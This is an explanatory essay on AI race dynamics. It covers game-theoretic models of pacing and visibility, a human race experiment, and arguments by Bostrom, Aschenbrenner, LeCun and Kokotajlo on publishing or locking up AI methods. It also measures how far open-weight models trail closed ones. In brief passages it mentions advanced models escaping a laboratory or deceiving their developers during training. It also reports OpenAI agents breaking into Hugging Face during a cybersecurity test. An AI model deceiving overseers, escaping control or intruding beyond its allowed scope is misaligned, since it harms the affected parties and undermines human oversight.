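In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and when it is high, rational firms very probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can first destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, because each firm now loses so little by waiting. That equilibrium returns only when detection is fast enough for a firm that stops first to be confident that its rival will soon follow. A modest improvement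 in visibility could therefore make such a race worse, even if a large one would make it better.

### Pacing when new models stay hidden

Stopping for good is an extreme choice. The same two economists wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* as several heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace. In its model, firms can speed up, slow down and resume at will. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is a firm's maximum development speed. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. They can pace, advancing exactly as fast as safety research, or race at full speed.

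A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year, and if both pace, at g(α − β). Racing therefore gives them extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β), at the price of a risk that pacing avoids. Joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly to the firms as the actual risk does, which may rise as they get further ahead of safety. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, pacing is at least as profitable as racing once the effective hazard reaches 0.1, which is close to a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year. Profit-seeking firms accept this much risk in the model because a disaster costs them only their future profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would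 pace at lower levels of risk.

Both firms may end up racing even when both would earn more by pacing. If the effective hazard lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria, so a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.25.

Visibility matters most within this range, because the longer a firm's newest models stay hidden before deployment, the bigger the head start it gets by cheating. The table shows the longest deployment lag at which firms can sustain pacing. It uses the values above, a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, and a hazard that does not depend on how far capability gets ahead of safety.

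| Yearly hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 4 years 7 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

If the hazard is very low, the firms race however well they can see each other's progress, and if it is very high, they can pace even when they see little. In between, shortening the lag can make pacing possible but can't guarantee it, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

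The calculation assumes that a hidden model can do no harm before its developer deploys it. It therefore leaves out the danger that a powerful model could escape from a laboratory or misbehave inside it during the lag.

### Why the models disagree

Models with one decision and models with many make different assumptions about what rivals can see. In models with one decision, rivals see each other's capability, which they can't change, and then choose a safety level. A small gap in capability makes the race more dangerous, and neither side can promise to be careful in return for the other's care. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, which have many decisions, firms see what their rivals do and can respond. A firm can hold back on the understanding that its rival will do the same, and punish a rival that doesn't.

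The effect of visibility also depends on how much worse a disaster would be for the loser than losing the race. In all the formal models, a disaster harms every competitor. But at maximum enmity in the 2013 model, a team that loses to a successful rival is as badly off as it would be after a disaster, so the shared danger gives it no reason to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the weaker firm keeps earning profits unless there is a disaster, so both firms want to avoid one.

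A catastrophe may also harm a state more than winning would benefit it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a model where two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause even if the other races. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, both prefer to pause together, but each must trust the other to do so. If they think it would be less bad still, states that are nearly level both race. The 15 per cent figure is loosely based on surveys of researchers, so the results show possible patterns and don't predict what any government will do.

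Roussel and colleagues also find that states race more readily when they are certain that superintelligence is possible. A publication that removed doubt about that possibility could therefore encourage racing, unless it also convinced states that the danger was greater than they had thought.

Open publication mostly provides the kind of visibility described in the one-decision models, because papers are better evidence of a laboratory's strength than of its restraint. A laboratory could keep publishing old results for months after pausing, or publish nothing while racing. Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful results depend on rivals seeing what each other are doing now, which would take something closer to inspection.

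### How people behaved in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race in pairs and analysed the decisions of 338 participants. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

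In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), choosing Unsafe earned a player 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the opponent did, and the player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points. But the winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of ending with nothing.

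Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the groups facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how they played.

The rules may partly explain the first result. Against an opponent who always played Safe, a player needed to choose Unsafe only once to win the whole prize instead of sharing it. In a nine-round race, that single choice carried only a 10 per cent risk, even in the most dangerous group.

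The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, so they are weaker evidence. In 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and in the fullest analysis their odds of choosing it were roughly 80 per cent higher. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

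The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out what players had done in the first round (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those in the lead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The researchers also did not assign players to be behind, and cautious players fall behind because they are cautious.

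The experiment can't show whether hiding progress would have helped, because all the pairs could follow the race. But people's responses to their opponents fit both kinds of model. People who see a rival cutting corners or being careful are more likely to do the same. The players also had no shared disaster to avoid, because only the winner could lose everything. Governments facing a common catastrophe might behave more cautiously.

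Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models. The models differed widely in how they responded to risk, their opponents and their position in the race. Some recalled the rules well but lost track of the current state of the game, so their choices are poor evidence about how people or governments would act.

### Publishing as a move in the race

All the formal models so far include visibility but not spillover. In the 2013 model, Birch gets no better at building AI when it sees Alder's level.

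Adding spillover to the earlier example shows how much this omission can matter. Let Alder's capability again be 1.6 and Birch's 0.6, with e = 1. If neither project can see the other's capability, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If both capabilities become known and nothing else changes, Alder's lead of 1.0 is enough to reduce the risk to zero. But if Alder reveals its level in a paper whose methods also lift Birch to 1.3, the lead shrinks to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 per cent.

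Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, do model spillover and let each team decide whether to be open. A team that opens its work gains δ from outside contributions, a better reputation and easier recruitment. Each rival gains its own amount, Δ, from using the work. (Earlier, Δ meant the gap between two teams.) Teams care only about their position relative to their strongest competitor.

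When there are two teams, a team opens its work if δ is larger than Δ. Suppose Alder is at 10 and Birch is at 6. If Birch publishes, it gains 2 and Alder gains only 1, because Alder already knows most of what is in the papers, so Birch publishes and narrows the gap from 4 to 3. If Alder publishes, it also gains 2, but Birch gains 3, so Alder keeps its work closed. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that teams further behind have more reason to be open.

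In this two-team version, no team publishes if that would worsen its relative position. A leader that shared its methods to reassure a laggard would be acting against its interests as the model defines them. With more teams, the result is less clear-cut, because it depends on how much a publication helps whichever competitor ends up strongest, and small errors in estimating this can change the result.

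Mladenovic and colleagues include no safety level or disaster in their model, so a narrower gap can't make their teams careless. They judge outcomes by total scientific progress. Their model helps to explain who publishes, but it can't show whether the world is safer as a result. *Racing to the Precipice* includes disaster but not publishing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the related choice of whether to withhold a model's weights.

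Other work treats the gap between leader and laggard as the main variable. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Spillover could then cause the danger by helping it catch up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising a related model by Stafford and others, report that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Helping the laggard might therefore make a race between bitter enemies safer, the reverse of what happens to Alder and Birch in the example above.

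A leader could also share knowledge on conditions. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards of leading are high, this works only if the gap between the two is moderate. Atoms for Peace rested on a similar bargain. India broke its promise to use a reactor only for peaceful purposes, which shows how hard it can be to share safe knowledge without also helping the recipient with the dangerous kind.

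## Does publishing AI methods make the race closer and more dangerous?

Bostrom argued in 2017 that publishing AI methods would probably make a race to superintelligence more dangerous by bringing rivals closer together in its last stage, when the leader might most need time to make its system safe. He also thought publication would make it harder for one small group to keep the benefits for itself. People who have argued about secrecy since then mostly disagree about whether a close race or a small group keeping the benefits is the worse danger. Some also doubt that a leader with time to spare would spend it on safety.

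### How openness could cost the leader its pause

Bostrom argues that publishing a method can speed up AI research because other researchers can use it without having to rediscover it. But companies invest in research because they hope to profit from ideas that others lack, so a rule that forced everyone to publish might reduce investment. Bostrom thinks a lab that chooses to be more open is more likely to speed up the whole field. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and more openness would help safety work less because researchers already publish most of it.

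He expects publication to have a modest effect on the speed of progress, and worries more that it will narrow the gap between competitors. Labs differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. Once they all have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more labs can work close to the frontier.

In Bostrom's example, the leader needs six months to install and test safety controls that it can add only to a finished system. As with Alder earlier, it can do this and stay first only if its lead is longer than this work takes. The danger also grows with the number of close competitors. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 19 per cent with two competitors and 65 per cent with ten.

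Making a system safe may also reduce its performance. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a leader far ahead can accept the slow version while its engineers look for a better one, but a leader with a close competitor probably can't.

Bostrom doubts that a close race would produce many AI systems of similar strength that keep one another in check, as some people hope. Labs that share methods and code may build systems with the same flaw, and these could all fail together. Competing systems also would not necessarily protect humans. He points out that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them.

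This argument applies mainly to the end of the race. A method that a lab publishes many years earlier will have spread by then anyway, so Bostrom thought a project might publish openly at first and stop later. But then nobody can treat its early openness as a promise to share the final result. OpenAI followed roughly this course. Its founders promised in 2015 to publish their work, and in 2023 the company withheld even the size of GPT-4.

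### Who would end up with the power

Elon Musk argued the opposite when he helped to found OpenAI in 2015. He said that if everyone has AI, no small group can have "AI superpower". Bostrom agrees that openness makes one developer less likely to gain a monopoly, but he isn't sure who would gain influence instead.

If everyone has the same algorithms, the owners of the most computer chips have the advantage. Those are mostly rich governments and large companies, so openness about methods could strengthen the people who are already powerful. But if chips are plentiful and researchers lack only a few ideas, openness helps small groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which a team of n people has this chance of finding any particular idea within y years:

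1 − e^(−rny)

Here r is the rate at which one person finds the idea. If ry is 0.1, one person working alone has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and a team of ten has about a 63 per cent chance. Suppose superintelligence requires three such ideas. If everyone works in secret, the team is almost 300 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If other people have already published two of them, the team is only about seven times as likely to find the last one. So openness could help some small group take control, which is the outcome Musk wanted to prevent.

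Bostrom also sees a danger in spreading power too widely. Advanced technology might one day make it cheap to engineer a destructive microbe and very expensive to defend against it. The more independent actors had that technology, the more likely one of them would be to release such a microbe. If there were fewer leading powers, they might find it easier to agree on controls.

### What Bostrom would publish anyway

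Bostrom strongly favours openness about safety techniques. Developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability. Tests quickly show whether a system can do a task, but a hidden flaw may not show up until it is too late. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' optimism. Because safety benefits everyone, they may also care more about it than developers do, and less about improving one company's product.

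Bostrom favours openness about goals for a different reason. If Birch, the trailing team in the earlier examples, knows what Alder plans to do with superintelligence and expects to share in the benefits, it has less to fear from losing. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this would reduce the enmity between the teams. Because a team could publish good intentions without meaning them, he also suggests arrangements that would give rivals a real stake in each other's success, such as owning shares in each other.

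His verdict on methods depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of people die each year. If superintelligence would save everyone still alive when it arrived, and only people alive today count, getting it a year sooner would be worth nearly one percentage point of extra risk that everyone dies. If future generations also count, and could include a thousand times as many people as are alive now, the same year is worth only about a thousandth of that risk. Counting only people alive today can therefore justify speed, but avoiding a catastrophe matters much more once future generations are included.

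Bostrom thinks a close race is more plausibly desirable for those who care mainly about the present generation. Most people would rather have a small but certain share of an enormous fortune than a small chance of getting all of it. If competition spreads the benefits more widely, people alive today may find it worth some danger. From the point of view of existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or permanent ruin, he judges the overall effect of a closer race to be negative.

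### The case for locking up the methods

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the leader in the race should protect its margin by keeping its methods secret. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he says that American labs should guard their new methods as closely as weapons designs.

He thinks protecting methods is more urgent than protecting weights, at least for now. A stolen model is soon out of date, but a lab can use a stolen training method in every model it builds afterwards. By his estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. A two-year lead in methods is therefore equivalent to having about ten times as much computing power, and a four-year lead to about a hundred times. He thinks American restrictions on chip sales raise the cost of computing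 for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. On these figures, one year's worth of leaked methods would cancel the effect of the restrictions.

In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner values the lead for the time it gives its holder to work on safety. The holder could "cash in" part of it by delaying for six months to study safety, or by moving much of its computing power to safety research. He thinks a lead of a year or two would leave a reasonable margin for this, while a lead of a month or two would leave none. He doesn't expect a treaty to provide the time, because each side would be too tempted to break it.

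He answers the objection that strict security would slow American research by arguing that keeping 90 per cent of the speed and all the secrets is better than losing the whole advantage to thieves. He also thinks the secrets can be kept, because perhaps a few dozen people at a lab need to know the important details of a breakthrough, and some trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour.

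His historical example is weaker. He says the German bomb project failed because Szilard kept the graphite measurement secret, but Park and colleagues' recalculations make that explanation hard to defend.

Aschenbrenner also believes that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would bring complete military dominance, and that a few months might be enough. If he is right, any lead long enough to give Alder time for safety work may also threaten Birch. He accepts this because he wants a democratic alliance to dominate, but China's government presumably does not accept it.

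*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that presenting AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. This is a fair worry about how governments might react to his essays. But the reply is less persuasive against secrecy, because a lab could protect its methods without publicly describing AI as a struggle for survival.

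American policy has not entirely matched Aschenbrenner's forecasts. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares those forecasts with later events and finds that commercial deals and looser export controls departed from the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

### The case that openness prevents concentrated power

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, is more worried about a few companies controlling what people learn. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) prints a speech he gave at the United Nations that year. LeCun expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. If those assistants come from a handful of American and Chinese companies, he argues, languages, cultures and democratic debate will suffer. He wants a variety of assistants for the same reason that countries need a variety of newspapers, and he thinks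 most countries can get this only by adapting open systems.

LeCun is promoting Project Tapestry, a collaboration in which countries and institutions would jointly train an open model. Each would keep its own data and exchange only updated parameters. He believes the result could eventually outperform closed models. He had earlier tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play a large part in such an effort, but they declined. According to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*, his new company, AMI Labs, also publishes research.

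LeCun calls the dangers of open AI "very widely overstated" and compares restricting access to limiting the use of the printing press in the fifteenth century. He also thinks that human-level AI is more than two or three years away and that today's language models won't lead to it. This is important to his argument, because if superintelligence isn't close, the leader has no final safety work to pause for, and publication can't take that pause away. But he makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he accepts that models can invent new things because a computer can check the answers. These skills would also help AI systems build better AI systems, so even on his account the exception may be what matters most in a race.

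Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more strategic case for openness in July 2024. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal them, and would leave start-ups and universities with less access than big companies and America's adversaries. In July 2025 he still wanted to spread the benefits of superintelligence widely, but wrote that safety concerns meant Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

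Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to leaving that decision to the companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he argues that an institution that controls access to frontier AI can start to see itself as the technology's governor. He doesn't accuse its leaders of bad intentions, but he thinks good intentions can't replace wide participation in science any more than they can replace democracy.

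The three men are right that Aschenbrenner's plan is dangerous because it would leave the most important knowledge with very few people. They say less about why openness would fix this. LeCun and Zuckerberg mostly defend open weights, which don't show people how to train the next model. Publishing methods does, but few people have enough chips to use them. LeCun's project at least tries to deal with this by pooling computing power.

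### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, used to think openness was bad for humanity. He feared an intense race that somebody would win by neglecting safety or using AI to seize power. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

He now thinks the race is happening anyway and that rivals will move about as fast as they can whatever the leader announces. He also expects the Chinese government to learn through espionage what American labs are doing, even if the American public does not. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which its leaders kept secret from most of Congress but failed to keep secret from Stalin.

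Kokotajlo's greatest concern is how few people would be in charge. He guessed in 2025 that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it, and he expects them to keep the most important systems secret for longer. A few dozen people might then have to decide whether a system more capable than themselves was safe. They would be in a hurry and would have reasons to believe that it was. Even if they succeeded, they would hold extraordinary power. Kokotajlo once hoped that well-meaning people would get there first, but he now thinks they would also be tempted to abuse their position.

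He would have companies publish how well their best internal systems perform and explain in public why they believe those systems are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers could study the models under close monitoring, and employees could criticise the company's safety claims without permission. The companies would still keep the weights away from terrorists. This openness is mostly about progress and safety, so it avoids much of the spillover that worried Bostrom.

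Kokotajlo's case depends heavily on the claim that rivals are already working as fast as they can. If they aren't, evidence of an approaching breakthrough could persuade a government to spend more, as the Soviet government did after Hiroshima. He says he isn't confident of his view and is even less confident of the particular policies.

A commenter on the post objected that informing the public would not give it any control. The commenter argued that whoever chose the system's goals would still hold the power, and that the American government could take over any attempt to make that choice democratically. This is a serious objection to relying on disclosure alone. But voters, courts and legislatures can't restrain a project they don't know about, so disclosure may be necessary even if it isn't enough.

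### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

The case for protecting the leader's margin is much weaker if the leader would use it to go faster. The early history of chatbots offers some evidence on this, though those systems were far less dangerous than superintelligence.

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly because executives feared that false answers would damage the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a competing chatbot within ten weeks. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. When the company began offering Claude to customers the next year, it explained that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

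Both companies were more cautious when they had no close competitor on the market, as Bostrom would predict. OpenAI ended that caution by releasing a product rather than publishing a paper. But it had built the product on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, so openness about methods had helped to create the competitor.

OpenAI's behaviour is harder to classify. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023, which is as long as the pause in Bostrom's example. But during those months it also released ChatGPT, which started the rush at its competitors. In July 2023, when it was widely regarded as the leader, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superintelligence. The team broke up in May 2024 after both of its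 leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

In these cases the companies used their leads mainly to delay releases, while they continued their research on more capable systems. Delaying a release helps if the product puts the public at risk, but it helps much less if a system could escape or deceive its developers during training, which is the danger Bostrom and Aschenbrenner want time to deal with.

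Another problem with Aschenbrenner's premise is that the lead he describes belongs to a country rather than a single lab. Suppose the best American lab is two years ahead of China but only two months ahead of another American lab. The leading lab can't spend the two years on safety unless the other lab also waits. Keeping methods from China doesn't solve this, though a government could by merging the labs or slowing them all down. Aschenbrenner does expect heavy government involvement, but the government might still prefer to use the lead for military advantage.

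The record offers fairly good evidence that a close competitor makes developers less careful, but much less evidence that they will be careful without one. A developer that believed its next system might kill everyone could behave better than these companies did, since they risked little more than embarrassment from a flawed chatbot.

### Can labs publish safety work without speeding up the race?

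*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that states publish their methods for making AI systems do what people intend (alignment methods) and keep their other AI methods secret. An out-of-control Chinese system would threaten Americans too, so both countries would gain if China used American alignment methods.

The essay first claims that alignment methods give no advantage over other countries and that a country loses nothing by publishing them. It then concedes that some methods improve both safety and capability. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, and engineers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The engineers then train the original model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

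Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method in 2017, as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the people in that test, a safety technique had improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger had. OpenAI used the same approach to make ChatGPT.

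For mixed methods like this one, the essay recommends leaving out the details that would help a competitor most, and accepting a small downside when that isn't possible. For instance, a lab could report that human raters tend to reward flattering answers without publishing how it trained its model on their ratings. Other developers would know to look for the problem, but they would find it harder to check the result. A lab could also use safety as an excuse to hide a method it simply wanted to keep to itself.

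Publishing a method can raise or lower the overall risk of disaster, depending on how much safer it makes a rival and how much it helps the rival to win. Suppose Alder has a 70 per cent chance of winning the race and a 10 per cent risk of disaster if it does, while Birch has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent risk. The overall risk is 22 per cent. Alder then publishes a technique that raises Birch's chance of winning to 40 per cent. If the technique also cuts Birch's risk of disaster to 30 per cent, the overall risk falls to 18 per cent. If it cuts Birch's risk only to 45 per cent, the overall risk rises to 24 per cent, even if Alder stays just as careful in the closer race.

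Tests for dangerous behaviour and tools for monitoring a finished model are usually safer to publish, because they help a developer notice a problem without making its model much more capable. But a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack could teach others to do the same, so a lab might publish the finding and send the exact prompts only to other developers.

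## How much frontier research is still published, and whom does secrecy delay?

The leading American AI companies now keep most of their new training methods secret, along with the weights of their best models. Chinese developers publish more of both. By most estimates, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to eight months. That gap is a poor measure of how long secrecy delays rivals, because they also learn from one another in ways that don't involve publication, and many lack the chips to use a published method anyway.

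### What developers still publish

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI did not publish the training method, but four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek described how it had built a similar model, R1. Google DeepMind has also become more guarded. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic.

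Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much computation a developer used to train a model, if the developer discloses enough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rates its figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, two Chinese models from December 2025, as likely, and its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 as speculative. It has no figures for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But Chinese developers don't publish everything either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody can rebuild the model from scratch.

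Open model weights are easier to count than published research. The research firm RedMonk classes 51 per cent of the 96 models it tracks as open in some form, according to a 2026 article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Nearly all the largest and most capable open models are Chinese. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, which replaced them as its flagship in April 2026. OpenAI moved slightly towards openness in 2025 by releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model less capable than its flagship. Some Chinese companies have added restrictions. Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model while giving away a much smaller one.

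RedMonk also finds that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, and that their reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business. The evidence that delays are growing is weak. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a delay of 264 days for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, none for Llama 3.1, R1 or gpt-oss, and eleven days for Kimi K3 in July 2026. RedMonk counts 96 days for Llama 3.1, apparently because it measures from Meta's first preview of the largest version.

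In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, teams further behind have more reason to be open, which fits this pattern fairly well. Meta closed its flagship, Muse Spark, when it had nearly caught up. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Muse Spark scores one point below GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Moonshot tightened its terms for the model that brought it closest to the frontier. Money could explain both decisions equally well, since a large model is expensive to train and brings in little if the developer gives it away.

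All these companies advertise their benchmark scores, and anyone with an account can test the models they sell access to. Rivals therefore know a good deal about released models but much less about internal ones. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In its report on the incident, OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to IM1, a research model it had kept for internal use. By disclosing this safety failure, OpenAI also revealed something about its progress.

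Openness about safety varies by company. Anthropic has never released the weights of its Claude models, but it publishes a lot of research on how models come to deceive their developers and how to detect it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether people could retrain it for harmful purposes. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published no assessment of its Llama 4 models against its own safety framework, and that the framework never committed Meta to publishing one. They found no way for outsiders to verify that any company follows its framework.

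### Which rivals a publication helps

A paper helps a rival only if the rival can use it and would not soon have had the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, include both conditions among the factors that decide whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would protect against misuse. They call the first absorption capacity (the skills and resources to apply a result) and the second counterfactual possession (whether someone would have had the knowledge without the publication). The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the result but not to find it soon themselves.

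Suppose three rivals read a paper by Alder, the leading project in the earlier examples. The first was already working on the same idea and would have found it in two months. It needs one month to apply the paper, so it saves a month. The second would have taken eighteen months to find the idea and needs four to apply the paper, so it saves fourteen. The third understands the paper but doesn't have enough chips to use it, so it saves nothing.

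Who benefits from a publication also depends on its form. Krakovna's point that code is riskier to share than a paper applies mainly to less skilled teams, which can't reconstruct the code themselves. People who couldn't train a model can still run one if they have its weights. A state-backed laboratory may therefore gain most from published methods, and a small criminal group from weights.

Shevlane and Dafoe leave out structural dangers such as military instability. Their factors can help predict how much Birch, the trailing project, learns from Alder's paper, but not whether the two are then more likely to fight.

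### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when closed models first reached an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI does this with its general index. Its later cybersecurity estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites outside data on general capability in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

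| Estimate | Skill | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier edition | General | 3 months on average |
| AISI, December 2025 | General | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

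How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short cybersecurity problems. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But AISI warned that open models might not soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

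The general estimates of the lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A true lag of seven or eight months would then look like four. However, the private tests may exaggerate the gap, according to the analysis, because testers sometimes run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

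Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not show how much publication shortened it. Suppose Birch trails Alder by a measured four months. Alder's papers saved Birch one month if it would have trailed by five without them, but eight months if it would have trailed by twelve.

The estimates also start from the date a closed model went on sale. Kokotajlo guesses that its developer first had it three to nine months earlier, so the leader's best internal model could be much further ahead of the open ones than any of these figures suggest.

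Keeping weights closed does not guarantee a lead. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released four closed-weight models that Epoch AI scores between 155.3 and 156.6, a difference well within its margins of error. Either the three companies found equally good methods separately, or they learned from one another without releasing weights.

### How knowledge spreads without publication

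After DeepSeek described R1, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but competitors knew from o1 that training a model to reason worked, so they knew what to pursue. Flerov had made a similar inference in 1942 from much less evidence, the absence of published fission papers. But OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, so R1 is not a clear case of independent discovery.

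Researchers who change jobs bring their knowledge of what worked and what failed. Knowing what failed is just as useful, and papers seldom report it. California, where many of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. Llama 4 had disappointed, but Meta's next flagship model was close to the frontier. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so nobody can say how much the new staff contributed. Such moves probably help American companies catch up with one another more than they help China catch up with them.

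Theft can cross borders more easily, as it did with the atomic bomb. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. One conviction is weak evidence of how common such theft is, because successful thieves seldom appear in court. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which people play governments and AI companies. It reports that stealing model weights or secret algorithms was among the most common moves. But the rules allowed players to steal, so their behaviour can't show how often real governments succeed.

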